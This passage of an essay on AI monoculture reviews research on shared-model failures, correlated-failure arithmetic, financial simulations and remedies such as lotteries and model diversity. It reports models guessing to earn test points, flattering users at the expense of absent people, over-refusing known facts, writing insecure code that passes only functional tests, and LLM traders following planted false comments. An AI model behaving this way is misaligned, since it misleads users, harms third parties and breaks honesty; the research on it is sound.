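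River metaphors for time are common in the output of models from three companies, so changing supplier would probably do little to vary the answers to this request. This doesn't show whether the cause is shared training text, shared rewards or an accurate reflection of how people talk about time.

### Admitting uncertainty

A model that doesn't know an answer can say so or guess. People relying on the answer would usually prefer that it say so, but many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, more than admitting ignorance does. If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would average −0.6 points, and the model would score better by saying it doesn't know.

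Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that scoring that rewards guesses keeps models guessing. They don't think new tests of honesty would help much while the best-known tests are still scored this way, so they propose changing the scoring of those tests. On their account, the usual performance measure discourages honesty as well as leaving it out.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews two explanations besides scoring. One is a mathematical argument that every language model will make false statements on some inputs. The other is that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings favours agreement over accuracy. The mathematical limit would apply whatever developers rewarded, but it can't explain why some models guess far more than others.

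Current models often fail to signal doubt. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% versus 40%), but a reader could not rely on the hedges. When a question left out something essential, such as which person or place it referred to, models mentioned what was missing or stated an assumption in only 27 of 471 attempts. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested models on simulated computer sessions, and the hardest kind of question was one whose correct answer was "cannot determine". Even the best models, GPT-5.5 and o3, got only 76.9% of these right.

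Models differ greatly, though, in how they respond to factual questions they can't answer correctly. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested models on increasingly obscure facts and distinguished wrong answers from refusals.

| Model | Wrong answers as a share of replies that were not correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini | 98–99% |
| Google's smaller Gemma models | 89–97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35% |
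| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% |
| GPT-5 nano and mini | 3–4% |

*PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on concepts that don't exist, found a similar spread among six older or smaller models. Llama 3.1 8B described an imaginary concept as if it were real 7.3% of the time, and Gemma 3 did so 73.3% of the time.

Guessing therefore doesn't meet the condition that the neglect extends across many deployments, at least for obscure facts. OpenAI's smaller models went from almost never refusing to almost always refusing within one generation, before Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, wrote that the dominant tests still rewarded guessing. Developers evidently had enough freedom to choose otherwise despite public tests. The figures don't show what changed, but OpenAI may have begun to reward refusals in its own training. If so, this would be the best available example of a quality that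 improved once a developer paid attention to it.

They also make the improvement look larger than it is, because users want a model that refuses when it should and answers otherwise. A model that refused every question would score a perfect 0% in the table and be useless. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* suggests that some newer models seem to have less factual knowledge than their predecessors because they refuse to state facts they have learned. In *PhantomBench*, the models that were best at rejecting imaginary concepts also tended to reject real ones.

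Because models differ so much, sharing one could matter. If every insurer used GPT-4.1 to answer customers' questions, customers would get a false answer nearly every time the model didn't know the right one, and no insurer would have a rival's better system to copy. GPT-5 mini's better habit of declining to answer when it doesn't know would spread just as widely if every insurer used that model, but so would any unnecessary refusals.

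### Flattery and the person who is not there

Someone who has quarrelled with their sister may ask a chatbot who was right. If it takes the user's side without good reason, the user may be pleased, but the sister may never get an apology. She isn't a customer and doesn't rate the answer, so serving her interests goes unrewarded, as does giving a job applicant a useful letter.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared responses from 11 models, made by seven developers, with human advice. The models endorsed what users had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than people did. The test included 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models took the poster's side in 51% of these, although the forum had decided in every case that the poster was in the wrong.

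The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or one designed not to flatter. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In a preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also found that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

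This is the only one of the four candidates with a direct human comparison on the quality itself. The comparison is demanding because the human answers came from professional columnists and the most popular forum replies, and ordinary friends may flatter more. The study also measured only what users said they intended to do, and nobody asked the other people in the quarrels whether they got an apology.

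Flattering AI may also affect friends and relatives by making people less inclined to ask them for advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI. Participants generally preferred to ask people close to them for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those with the flattering AI than among those with the neutral one. The effect was small but lasted all three weeks.

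#### Whether customers want more flattery

Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again, and argue that developers therefore have little incentive to correct it. An experiment by two economists, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), points the other way. It had 1,500 people make choices in 30 settings, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the choice with an AI, which gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it.

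The flattering advice nevertheless brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with people who had no AI to consult. About 82% of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed had predicted it would drive them apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think users learned something useful from the AI and took into account its tendency to agree with them.

Both results can be right. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a more candid one, while Conlon and Schwardmann's main comparison was with no chatbot at all. A flattering adviser may be better than none but worse than an honest one. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their AI more flattering, it did less to bring people together. Investment choices also differ from family quarrels, in which the user has a reputation to defend and the AI has only the user's account.

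Extra flattery made the AI seem less useful and less enjoyable, and slightly reduced people's willingness to use it again. Customers may like the current amount of flattery but not want more. That would fit Conlon and Schwardmann's finding of no rise in flattery over time among 102 other models from 17 companies. Developers apparently haven't been competing to increase flattery or to reduce it, though OpenAI did withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025 after users found it too flattering. Users can complain about a fawning tone, but they are unlikely to report that a chatbot was unfair to someone else.

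A developer that wanted to reward fairness to absent people would first need a reliable measure. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that two tests of flattery ranked the same models in opposite orders. Gemini flattered most on a test of factual agreement and least on a test of personal approval. Judging a model by a single answer can also mislead. In *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of advice about romantic relationships, models grew more approving of a user's conduct as the conversation went on, and GPT-5 Mini's approval grew much more than Gemini 3 Flash's.

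*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models which deferred less to a user's opinion also deferred less to a source described as reliable. A developer that tried to reduce flattery by training only against agreement might end up with a stubborn model instead of a fair one.

### Common incentives or a common model

Flattery appeared in models from all seven developers that Cheng and colleagues tested, and code vulnerable to log injection appeared in all seven model families in the coding study, so no single model can be the cause of either problem. The likely common incentives are users' approval for flattery and functional tests for insecure code. But all these developers also trained their models on similar human writing, and the present data can't separate the effect of the rewards from that of the text.

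XPath injection and guessing are different because some suppliers' models largely avoid them. If all customers share one model, their choice of model determines whether everybody gets the fault or nobody does. Sharing alone doesn't change the average amount of neglect, as with rejection letters that a model writes well by accident. The average gets worse only if customers tend to pick a model that is bad at what they don't check.

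The results of Zhao and colleagues contain a small example. The middle column averages each model's results over three coding frameworks. The last column covers only tasks that all four models solved, so it compares the models' caution on the same tasks.

| Model | Tasks with a working solution | Secure share on tasks all four solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 51% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41% | 21.4% |
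| Kimi K2 | 33% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17% | 30.4% |

The two columns are in exactly opposite order. Customers who looked only at whether code worked would all have chosen Claude 4 Sonnet, and 18.3% of their solutions to these tasks would have been secure. If they had divided evenly among the four models, 23.0% would have been. On this evidence, sharing the most popular model would have reduced security, an unrewarded quality, because customers chose the model only for whether its code worked.

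Four models are too few to establish a rule, and the last column is based on fewer than 40 tasks in each framework. Kadam's results for 2026 suggest that the order has since changed and that the most capable models now write the safest code. If so, customers who all chose the best coding model would get better security than customers who chose a variety of models, even if none of them considered security.

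Researchers could settle this part of the question for code fairly easily by comparing shared and independent models on the same weakness in the same tasks. Santos de Moura and colleagues have released their programs and test results. For each of the 31 types of weakness, a researcher could compare 20 hypothetical firms that all use the model with the best functional score against 20 that spread their work over the seven families. The difference in the share of insecure programs would be the effect of sharing, and it might well be positive for some weaknesses and negative for others.

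That calculation would not explain why log injection persists in every family. To find out, researchers would also have to vary the reward, as in the experiment with small models proposed for rejection letters. Code would be a better subject than letters because a program can instantly check whether the code removes the line breaks, so nobody has to rate it.

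## When simultaneous losses are worse than scattered ones

If every firm uses the same coding model, the average amount of insecure code may rise, fall or stay the same. The more predictable effect is that failures happen together. If the average stays the same, society is worse off only when failures do more harm together than apart, which is true of only some kinds of harm.

### The arithmetic for many deployments

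Suppose 100 hospitals each use an AI system to assign beds, and on any given day each system has a 5% chance of failing. As with two deployments, let E1 equal 1 if the first system fails and 0 otherwise, and so on up to E100. The number of failures, F, is the sum of these. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so for n deployments with failure chance p,

average of F = np.

Here that is 5, whatever the correlation. The spread is another matter. The variance of a sum, which is the square of its standard deviation, is the sum of all the separate variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair. There are n variances of p(1−p) each and n(n−1) covariances of ρp(1−p) each, so

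variance of F = np(1−p)[1 + (n−1)ρ].

If the hospitals' systems fail independently, the standard deviation of the daily number of failures is 2.2, and about three days in four have between three and seven failures. If the correlation is 0.26, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found between models from different families, the standard deviation is 11.3. If the correlation is 1, the standard deviation is 21.8, because all 100 systems fail on one day in twenty and none fail on the other nineteen.

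The covariance part grows roughly with the square of n, so checking deployments one at a time can miss it. *Liquidity-Based Audit of Algorithmic Trading Strategies* (2026) argues that trading programs responding to the same market conditions can each pass an individual audit while their combined losses grow quadratically.

| 100 hospitals, 5% chance of failure each | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.26 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
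| Average number of failures | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 2.2 | 11.3 | 21.8 |
| Average damage if F failures cost F² | 30 | 152 | 500 |
| Average number of failures where the backup hospital has failed too | 0.25 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Chance that 20 or more fail | 1 in 10 million | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that 3 or more fail | 88% | 47% | 5% |

The correlation alone is enough to calculate the first four rows but not the last two, for the reason Chen gave about groups of three or more models. For those two rows, the middle column assumes that each hospital has a 51% chance of sharing a common outcome and otherwise fails or works independently.

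### Harms that add up and harms that multiply

If each failure makes 40 patients wait an extra hour, the extra waiting averages 200 hours a day in every column of the table, whether the failures are scattered or simultaneous. A health minister might still dread the day when all 100 systems fail, but the total over several years would be about the same.

The result changes if damage grows faster than the number of failures. Suppose one repair team serves all the hospitals and needs a day for each. If five systems fail, the hospitals wait one, two, three, four and five days, or 15 days in total. If all 100 fail, the total is 5,050 days. The third row of the table shows a similar case, in which damage is the square of the number of failures. Average damage then equals the square of the mean number of failures plus the variance, so for a given mean, it rises with the variance.

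However, a fault in shared software may need only one repair. If the team could fix all 100 systems in a single day, the total wait would be 100 days. Since this would happen on one day in twenty, the average would be 5 days, compared with about 17 for independent failures that need separate repairs. Simultaneous failure is therefore worse when the victims compete for help, but it can be less harmful when the same help reaches all of them.

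Correlation raises the risk of crossing a threshold well above the average number of failures and lowers the risk of crossing one below it. If ambulances can divert patients until 20 hospitals have failed, independent failures almost never exhaust the spare beds, while fully correlated failures do so on 5% of days. If the region can't cope with three failures, independent failures overwhelm it on 88% of days, and fully correlated ones still do so on only 5%. The public debate is mostly about high thresholds, which is reasonable, since a region that broke down at three failures would already be in trouble.

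Another reason to prefer scattered failures is that people can turn to a system that still works. Suppose each hospital has one neighbour as its backup. The number of failed hospitals whose neighbour has failed too is on average

n[p² + ρp(1−p)],

which is n times the joint failure rate given earlier for two deployments. It rises from 0.25 to 5, a factor of twenty, although the number of failures is the same. A paper list of beds would serve as a backup however similar the software was.

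Comparison with working systems can also reveal faults in the others. Suppose a fault moves elderly patients down the queue. If five of 100 hospitals have the fault, an inspector who compares waiting times may find it in ten days. If all 100 have it, no hospital looks unusual, and finding it may take 100 days. With a 5% chance of the fault in each system, the average harm is 50 hospital-days if faults are independent and 500 if they are fully shared. Sudden breakdowns can be easier to recognize when they are shared. Five scattered breakdowns might each look like bad luck, but if 100 hospitals lost their bed systems in one morning, everyone would know within hours.

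### Steady neglect

Very little of this applies when nearly every system already fails. Suppose 100 employers use AI to write rejection letters, and each system has a 98% chance of writing useless ones. On average, 98 employers send useless letters. If damage grew with the square of that number, moving from independent systems to a single shared one would raise the average damage from 9,606 to 9,800, or by 2%. Any threshold that 98 useless systems would cross has almost certainly been crossed already.

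As in the earlier example of ten employers, the chance that somebody has a good system changes much more, from 87% with 100 independent systems to 2% with a shared one. So if sharing makes steady neglect worse, it does so by removing the better system that people could have switched to or compared theirs against.

Having an alternative to switch to and having an example to learn from are not equally valuable in every case. Few people choose where to apply for a job by the quality of the rejection letters, so an employer that writes good ones is of little direct use to people who apply elsewhere, though other employers can still learn from its example. A firm that buys a coding model can benefit in both ways, because it can switch to a supplier whose model avoids a particular weakness and can see from the comparison that the weakness is avoidable.

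Long-neglected security flaws in code can also cause sudden losses. Once an attacker discovers that a precaution is missing, many firms need the same few security specialists in the same week. According to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026), the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), an EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system, has warned that the time between an attacker's first use of a flaw and widespread automated attacks could shrink from weeks to hours. Firms would then have little time to wait for help. Using different models would not spread the attacks out over time if all the models left out the same precaution, as the seven model families in the coding study did with log injection.

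### Financial markets

Finance has the richest evidence on simultaneous losses, because supervisors have studied them for decades. A report by the ESRB's scientific advisers (ESRB, 2025) traces threats to the financial system to five sources, including common exposures, borrowing and a lack of substitutes. It ranks the uniformity of AI models third among the features of AI that could make such threats worse, behind the difficulty of monitoring AI and the small number of providers.

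The European Central Bank (ECB) returned to the subject in November 2026, when its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warned of "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers". A special feature in the same issue, Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026), examined how banks and asset managers use AI. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the study found that institutions can share a risk even when they use AI for different tasks, and that AI can also affect them through the businesses they finance.

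This makes a shared loss possible, but the loss wouldn't necessarily be larger than separate ones. If one supplier's failure stops credit scoring at one bank and fraud checks at another, the two losses may simply add up. Each loss would make the other worse if, for instance, both banks had to sell the same assets to raise cash.

Trading differs from the hospital example because one trader's mistake can offset another's. Suppose 100 traders each mistakenly buy or sell one share. If they err independently, most of the trades cancel out, leaving an imbalance of about 8 shares on average. If they all make the same mistake, the imbalance is 100 shares. Shared errors therefore do more damage even if the damage is only proportional to the imbalance.

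#### A simulation of AI-managed savings

In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated a stock market in which AI agents manage part of people's savings. The agents follow programmed rules and are not language models, but Kohli based the similarity of their opinions on measurements of real language models. Share prices start from the daily returns of 20 large American companies between 1990 and 2022. Half of the agents sell shares when prices become unusually volatile, and 30% halve a client's shareholding after a loss of more than 15%.

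One provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. If the agents' models were that concentrated, their opinions would be equivalent to about 2.0 independent ones under the formula for effective votes, however many clients they had. Spreading the clients evenly over more providers would raise this to at most about 3.5, because the opinions of different providers' models partly overlap.

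Kohli measured harm as the market fall that the agents cause over five days, using the size of fall that only 1% of five-day periods exceed. This fall was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5% and 2.16% when they managed 15%. A share fifteen times as large therefore did about three and a half times the damage. The model assumes, in line with research on trading, that a sale's effect on the price grows with the square root of its size, so damage to prices grows more slowly than the number of sellers. Simultaneous failures are so harmful in the repair example because the opposite is true there.

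Kohli also works out a simpler case in which damage can grow faster. Suppose price effects are proportional to sales, and a fall sets off automatic selling that causes a further fall κ times as large, which sets off more selling, and so on. Adding up the series gives

total fall = initial fall / (1 − κ).

The number κ is proportional to the share of the market that follows the selling rule. If κ is 0.4, the total fall is 1.67 times the initial one. Doubling that share raises κ to 0.8 and the total fall to five times the initial one, and at κ = 1 the selling would not stop on its own. In the full simulation, however, Kohli estimated κ at only 0.06, even with proportional price effects, selling rules for every client and agents in charge of 20% of the market.

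Sharing a model did not make market-wide selling worse. Among agents with strong opinions, the severe fall was 1.44% with a single provider and 2.05% with fully independent opinions. An opinion usually moves money from one company's shares to another's, so a shared opinion distorts individual companies' share prices without much affecting the whole market. The whole market falls when many agents' selling rules respond to the same signal at once. Giving clients' rules different settings cut the severe fall by 52%. Replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones changed it by 0.2%, well within the margin of error.

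Sharing a provider did matter when that provider's model went wrong. Kohli gave all of one provider's agents a falsely pessimistic view for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05% when that provider served 80% of the agents, but by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When every provider's agents received the false view, the market fell by about 1.2% to 1.3%, whether there were ten equal providers or a dominant one.

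Each fall is smaller in a diverse market, but the first two figures leave out how often falls would happen. If every provider has the same small chance of going wrong in a given year, ten equal providers will have ten times as many episodes as one. Ten falls of 0.19% total 1.9%, while a fall of 1.05% from the dominant provider and perhaps 0.5% in total from its four small rivals come to about 1.5%. On these figures, concentration makes the worst fall larger but the average yearly loss slightly smaller. It is more dangerous overall only if a fall of 1% breaks something that would survive several falls of 0.2%.

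Borrowing can create such a threshold. A fund that has borrowed 90% of the money it invests loses half of its own money when prices fall by 5% and all of it when they fall by 10%. Kohli's model contains no borrowing funds or banks, so it can't show whether the falls would cause bankruptcies. But Kohli also replayed seven periods of market stress with agents in charge of 10% of the market, which shows when the falls would come at a bad time. In the 2020 crash, the agents added 8.6 percentage points to a fall of about 40%. In 2008, when prices fell more slowly, the agents sold early and bought back before the bottom, and the final fall was 1.5 points smaller.

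The crash of October 1987 is a precedent for common selling rules. Investors had $60 billion to $90 billion of shares under "portfolio insurance", which used formulas to sell shares as prices fell, and a handful of institutions did much of the selling. They didn't need a common supplier to sell together, because they shared a strategy. This supports Kohli's emphasis on rules, though one crash can't show how much smaller the fall would have been without them.

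#### When agreement helps

Ross, So and colleagues tested actual language models in an invented market with one asset. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, begin with the variance of the average trader's error:

variance = (1−ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Here σ² is the variance of one trader's error and N is the number of traders. This is the hospital formula divided by N², which turns the variance of a total into the variance of an average. Adding traders shrinks the first term toward zero, but not the second. With the correlation measured among seven models, about half of a single model's variance would remain no matter how many traders joined.

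They then used language models in place of traders who bought and sold at random. In each run, all the models were copies of one model, made by either Anthropic or Google. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90, and the models received a good estimate of it. The more copies there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. Because the shared information was accurate, the models' agreement corrected the price faster.

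In another version, every trader also read eight comments claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. As the share of traders that were language models rose to 100%, the average pricing error grew to five to seven times its level with random traders alone. Only 42% to 68% of the models' trades pushed the price towards the true value, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

In these results, if the pricing error with random traders is set at 1, accurate information can remove at most 1, while false information adds roughly 4 to 6. If pricing errors simply add up over time, even models that priced the asset perfectly in normal times would do more harm than good once false information prevailed more than 14% to 20% of the time. The break-even point would be lower for the models in the experiment, which did not price perfectly, and lower still if large errors do disproportionate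 damage.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the harm came from sharing a model. The traders all read the same false comments, which included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, and Ross and colleagues never mixed different language models in one market. Ten different models might have followed the comments just as uniformly. The version with false comments had only three runs per setting. Simulations by ECB researchers provide some evidence against uniform herding. Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance* reports that language models behaved in a less coordinated but more unpredictable way than trading agents trained by reinforcement learning.

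For now, few AI systems could sell in unison without a person's approval. In a speech reported by The Brussels Times, ECB president Christine Lagarde cited a 2026 survey in which 5% of asset managers gave AI at least some autonomy over trades or investment recommendations. AI advice can still lead the people who read it to make similar decisions, but nobody has yet measured this effect in a real crash.

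Lagarde also described a real case of many users losing a service at once. In June 2026 an American export-control order led a provider to suspend two advanced models, abruptly cutting off European users. The provider restored one model weeks later, while the other remained available only to organisations that the US government had vetted. Users who could switch to another company's model may have lost little more than time. The case would be evidence of extra harm only if users lost more because others had lost access too.

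### How a freight market spread out demand

A market can also correct a shared choice after it has been made. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari tested this in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) by having language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google arrange deliveries in a simulated freight market. Each of 50 shippers had one load a day for 30 days and ranked three of 20 carriers. If the first carrier had no room, the load went to the second, then the third. Carriers with more demand than they could serve raised their prices the next day.

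On the first day, the three companies' models most often chose the same carrier. In the main runs, which used an OpenAI model, the three most popular carriers received 79% of first choices. By the end of the month their share had fallen to 42%, compared with 18% when shippers chose at random. Once the popular carriers were full, shippers tried others, including new carriers that had no ratings. When Ezaki and colleagues slowed the price changes, the carrier that was most popular at first lost its lead more slowly but ended with about the same share, so limited capacity seems to have caused most of the shift. Shippers paid for this shift, as the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 and their gain from each delivery halved.

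When a simple formula ranked carriers identically for every shipper, only 23% of loads found a carrier, compared with about 90% when language models chose. Every shipper asked the same three carriers, which could hold at most about a quarter of a day's freight, while other carriers had plenty of room. A shared ranking can thus leave people unserved even when working alternatives exist. This probably happened less with language models partly because their shippers had different priorities, such as low cost or reliability.

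Dividing the shippers among the three companies' models had no clear effect on concentration, though with five runs the researchers could have missed a modest one. Showing shippers how much room each carrier had left reduced the top three's share to 29% and doubled their gain. All 50 shippers used the same instructions apart from their priorities, so Ezaki and colleagues treat the first day's agreement as a worst case.

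The market corrected itself because a rejected load immediately hurt the shipper. It didn't correct poor reliability, which affected a carrier's reviews but never its deliveries. Useless rejection letters go uncorrected too, because a vendor never runs out of them, its price doesn't rise when every employer sends them, and the employer bears almost none of the harm.

### Data that would show a loss from sharing

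To show that a real loss was larger because it was shared, researchers would need to know the harm per failure as well as the number of failures. Suppose a broken bed system costs a hospital £10,000 when it fails alone and £15,000 when 40 others fail on the same day. The extra £5,000 could be due to the systems failing together, or to something else, such as a flu epidemic that overloaded the systems and made each breakdown more expensive.

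The suspension of the two models in June 2026 offers a better test, because conditions at individual European firms did not determine its timing. Among firms that relied on the suspended models, researchers could compare those whose competitors also relied on them with those whose competitors used something else. Both groups lost the models on the same day. If the firms were similar in size, industry and dependence on AI, and customers lost more per affected firm in the first group, that would be evidence that sharing the models increased the harm.

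This comparison requires records of which model each firm used, for what task and with what backup. Existing surveys are a poor substitute. EconoTimes reports that their definitions, populations and questions differ too much to compare them directly, and that Weistroffer calls for better data on AI use.

In financial markets, researchers would need to know which model and which selling rule produced each trade. Supervisors could learn a good deal from less detailed data. Kohli proposes that investment platforms report only the sum of their AI agents' trades, with some random noise added to protect clients. Across 240 simulated economies, a measure based on total trading by agents, public prices and the sensitivity of prices to sales explained 56% of the variation in later severe falls, while the concentration of providers explained none of it. If real markets behave similarly, supervisors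 will not be able to identify fragile markets by counting how many firms use each model.

Researchers studying steady neglect need to record how long it lasts. They could choose a quality such as the usefulness of rejection letters and track it in industries where almost every employer uses the same model and in others where employers use several. They would note when each employer first asked its vendor for an improvement and whether it had seen a better version elsewhere. Longer delays in the industries that share one model would suggest that sharing had prolonged the neglect, especially if employers in the other industries had often copied a rival's letters.

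## Whether variety or central repair better limits the damage

An employer unhappy with its rejection letters can look for another supplier or ask its current one to improve them. Critics of monoculture recommend something like looking elsewhere for society as a whole, through more suppliers, more models or deliberate randomness. Defenders reply that a fault in a shared system has to be found and fixed only once. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to trace in a shared system, because one ranking directly determines who gets hired. With many algorithms, who gets hired also depends on how the rankings interact and the order in which firms hire.

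To remedy chance failure, it is enough to stop the same people from losing every time, but remedying steady neglect requires supplying what was missing.

### Randomised decisions

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue for lotteries among people who compete for jobs, medicines and other scarce goods. They start from the philosopher John Broome's idea that people can have claims to a good, and that a slightly stronger claim doesn't cancel a weaker one. Always choosing the highest score ignores the weaker claims. A lottery weighted by the strength of claims would give everyone who has one a chance. Scores are also uncertain, and a small error can put someone below a fixed cutoff and leave them with no chance at all.

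A full lottery can produce absurd results. If one patient has a 99% chance of surviving with a treatment and another has a 1% chance, few people would want a lottery to give it to the second. Jain, Creel and Wilson therefore also propose a partial lottery, which accepts the strongest claims, rejects the weakest and draws among the rest. Suppose 1,000 people apply to four employers that share a ranking, and each employer can interview 250. If all four interview the top 250, the other 750 get no interview. In a partial lottery, each employer interviews the top 125 and draws another 125 from the next 250. If those 250 have equal chances, each has a 1 in 16 chance of getting no interview, and the total number without one falls to about 641.

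Employers lose some accuracy, but in simulations where the strength of claims followed a bell curve, total exclusion fell by more than 20% for a loss of about 2% in expected success when there were at least three decision-makers. The researchers also used Swiss records to predict which unemployed people would still be jobless after a year, so that scarce help could go to them. In the data, 44% of people were still jobless after a year. Among the quarter with the highest predicted risk, the share was 63.3%, and a partial lottery for half the places lowered it by only 0.8 percentage points.

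A more selective method trains 11 models on different samples of the data and holds a draw only where they disagree about who belongs in the top quarter. With one type of model, this method put 32% of the places into the draw and lost 0.2 points. Jain, Creel and Wilson would not use lotteries in criminal trials, because defendants' guilt doesn't depend on how they compare with other defendants.

Lotteries give applicants some protection against rejection by every employer, which no employer pays for. They don't improve the rejection letters, because the draw only changes who receives one. Few employers would adopt lotteries voluntarily, but a shared vendor could add the draw for all its clients in a single update. The quickest way to randomise a market may therefore be through the central supplier that critics distrust.

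### Several suppliers

The same dispute arose earlier in computer security. Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, argued that critics of monoculture overlook the drawbacks of variety. A company with two operating systems needs expertise in both, and one system that experts have locked down can be safer than two that less expert staff have set up.

Two suppliers also provide very little variety. In *Software Monoculture*, Schneier contrasts them with South American potatoes, which come in hundreds of varieties, and warns that a network is roughly as secure as its weakest part. Suppose each of two systems has an independent 5% chance of a serious hole. If an attacker can reach the whole network through either one, the risk of a break-in is 9.75%, up from 5% with one system. If each system can instead do the other's work, the risk of losing both is 0.25%. A second supplier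 is therefore useful as a backup but can add risk if both systems guard the same network.

With AI models, the gain is smaller than the second calculation suggests, because models from different families share many of their errors. A second supplier can still restore an unrewarded attribute if its model happens to be better on it, as with the coding models that avoid XPath injection. But the buyer has to notice the difference, and testing only whether the code works won't reveal it.

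Jain and colleagues, writing on bottlenecks, describe a wider kind of variety, in which systems judge people on different features and by different values. Fishkin, whose theory they follow, also calls for more than one authority to decide which roles and goals are worth pursuing. A city council that has to justify its decisions to voters offers this variety even if it buys from the same vendor as everyone else, while ten vendors offer none if they all sell to employers that count recruiters' hours. For attributes that no customer rewards, variety among principals probably matters more than variety among suppliers.

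### Models told to differ

Firms might also get variety by using one supplier's software in different ways. In an example from *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), half of all applicants are highly productive, and two firms' AI systems can each read either CVs or covering letters, which are equally informative. The share of hires who are highly productive is 69% if both systems read the same type of document and 73% if they read different types.

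The two systems would have to make different choices without consulting each other. Ballestero and colleagues tested whether language models can do this by asking 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a flower. In one version any valid answer would do, and in another the aim was to give a different answer from a partner. People could earn a $1 bonus for doing so, while the models were only told that there would be a reward.

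| How often two participants gave the same answer | People | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer would do | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The models seem to have understood the task, since their written reasoning often discussed choosing something obscure. Raising their randomness setting helped, but people still did better. Asking each model to list 100 valid answers and then pick one at random reduced agreement between copies to 12%. Using a different model reduced it further, to 8%, without any special procedure. These models were available in November 2025, and newer ones may do better.

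In this experiment, variety was the missing attribute, and promising a reward for it restored some of it. The same instruction would do little for rejection letters, because ten letters can be worded differently and still all omit the reason for the rejection.

### Different errors from the same data

Sometimes an industry has only one good source of training data. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether a developer can use that source to train k models that rarely all fail the same person. In their setting, each model gives a yes-or-no answer, there is a correct answer for each person, and each model must be accurate on its own.

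A model can be wrong about someone because the data represent that person badly, and retraining on the same data will then help very little. A number called the seed determines the random choices made during training, and those choices can also cause the error. In that case, retraining with a new seed may give the right answer.

The main guarantee applies to training methods that are "pointwise replicable". This means that if a developer trains two models with the same seed on two separate samples of data, they will give the same answer about any particular person with probability at least 1 − ρ. Suppose such a method is wrong about someone with probability q, which must be below one half. Then, for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of the samples the developer might have drawn,

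chance that all k models are wrong about that person ≤ (2q + √ρ)^k.

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues consider the answer that each seed gives on most samples. A seed whose usual answer is wrong must err at least half the time, so if the average error is q, at most a fraction 2q of seeds have a wrong usual answer. On most samples, at most a fraction √ρ of seeds depart from their usual answer. The chance that a new seed fails on such a sample is therefore at most 2q + √ρ, and because the k seeds are independent, the chance that they all fail is the product of their individual chances.

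If q is 10% and ρ is 0.0001, five models trained on one sample will all be wrong about the person at most 0.04% of the time, except on the 1% or fewer of samples that are unusually bad. Five copies of a single model would all be wrong 10% of the time. But the data needed for replicability grows roughly with 1/ρ², which is 100 million in this example, while training five models on separate samples takes only five times as much data as training one. Cohen and colleagues recommend separate samples unless the developer needs replicability for another reason.

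No choice of seeds can compensate for people missing from the data. If a group makes up one person in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including none of them, and all k models may then reject its qualified members. With a sample of 5,000, the chance is 0.7%.

A shared base model adds a further risk. Suppose that half of all possible base models give a system a 20% chance of failing a particular person, and the other half give it no chance of doing so. Five systems that otherwise vary independently are then 16 times as likely to all fail that person if they share one base model as they are if each has its own.

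The guarantee requires an error rate below one half, so it does not cover rejection letters when nearly all of them are useless. The method spreads mistakes across different people, but only on questions where someone has already recorded the right answers.

### How OpenAI withdrew a flattering model

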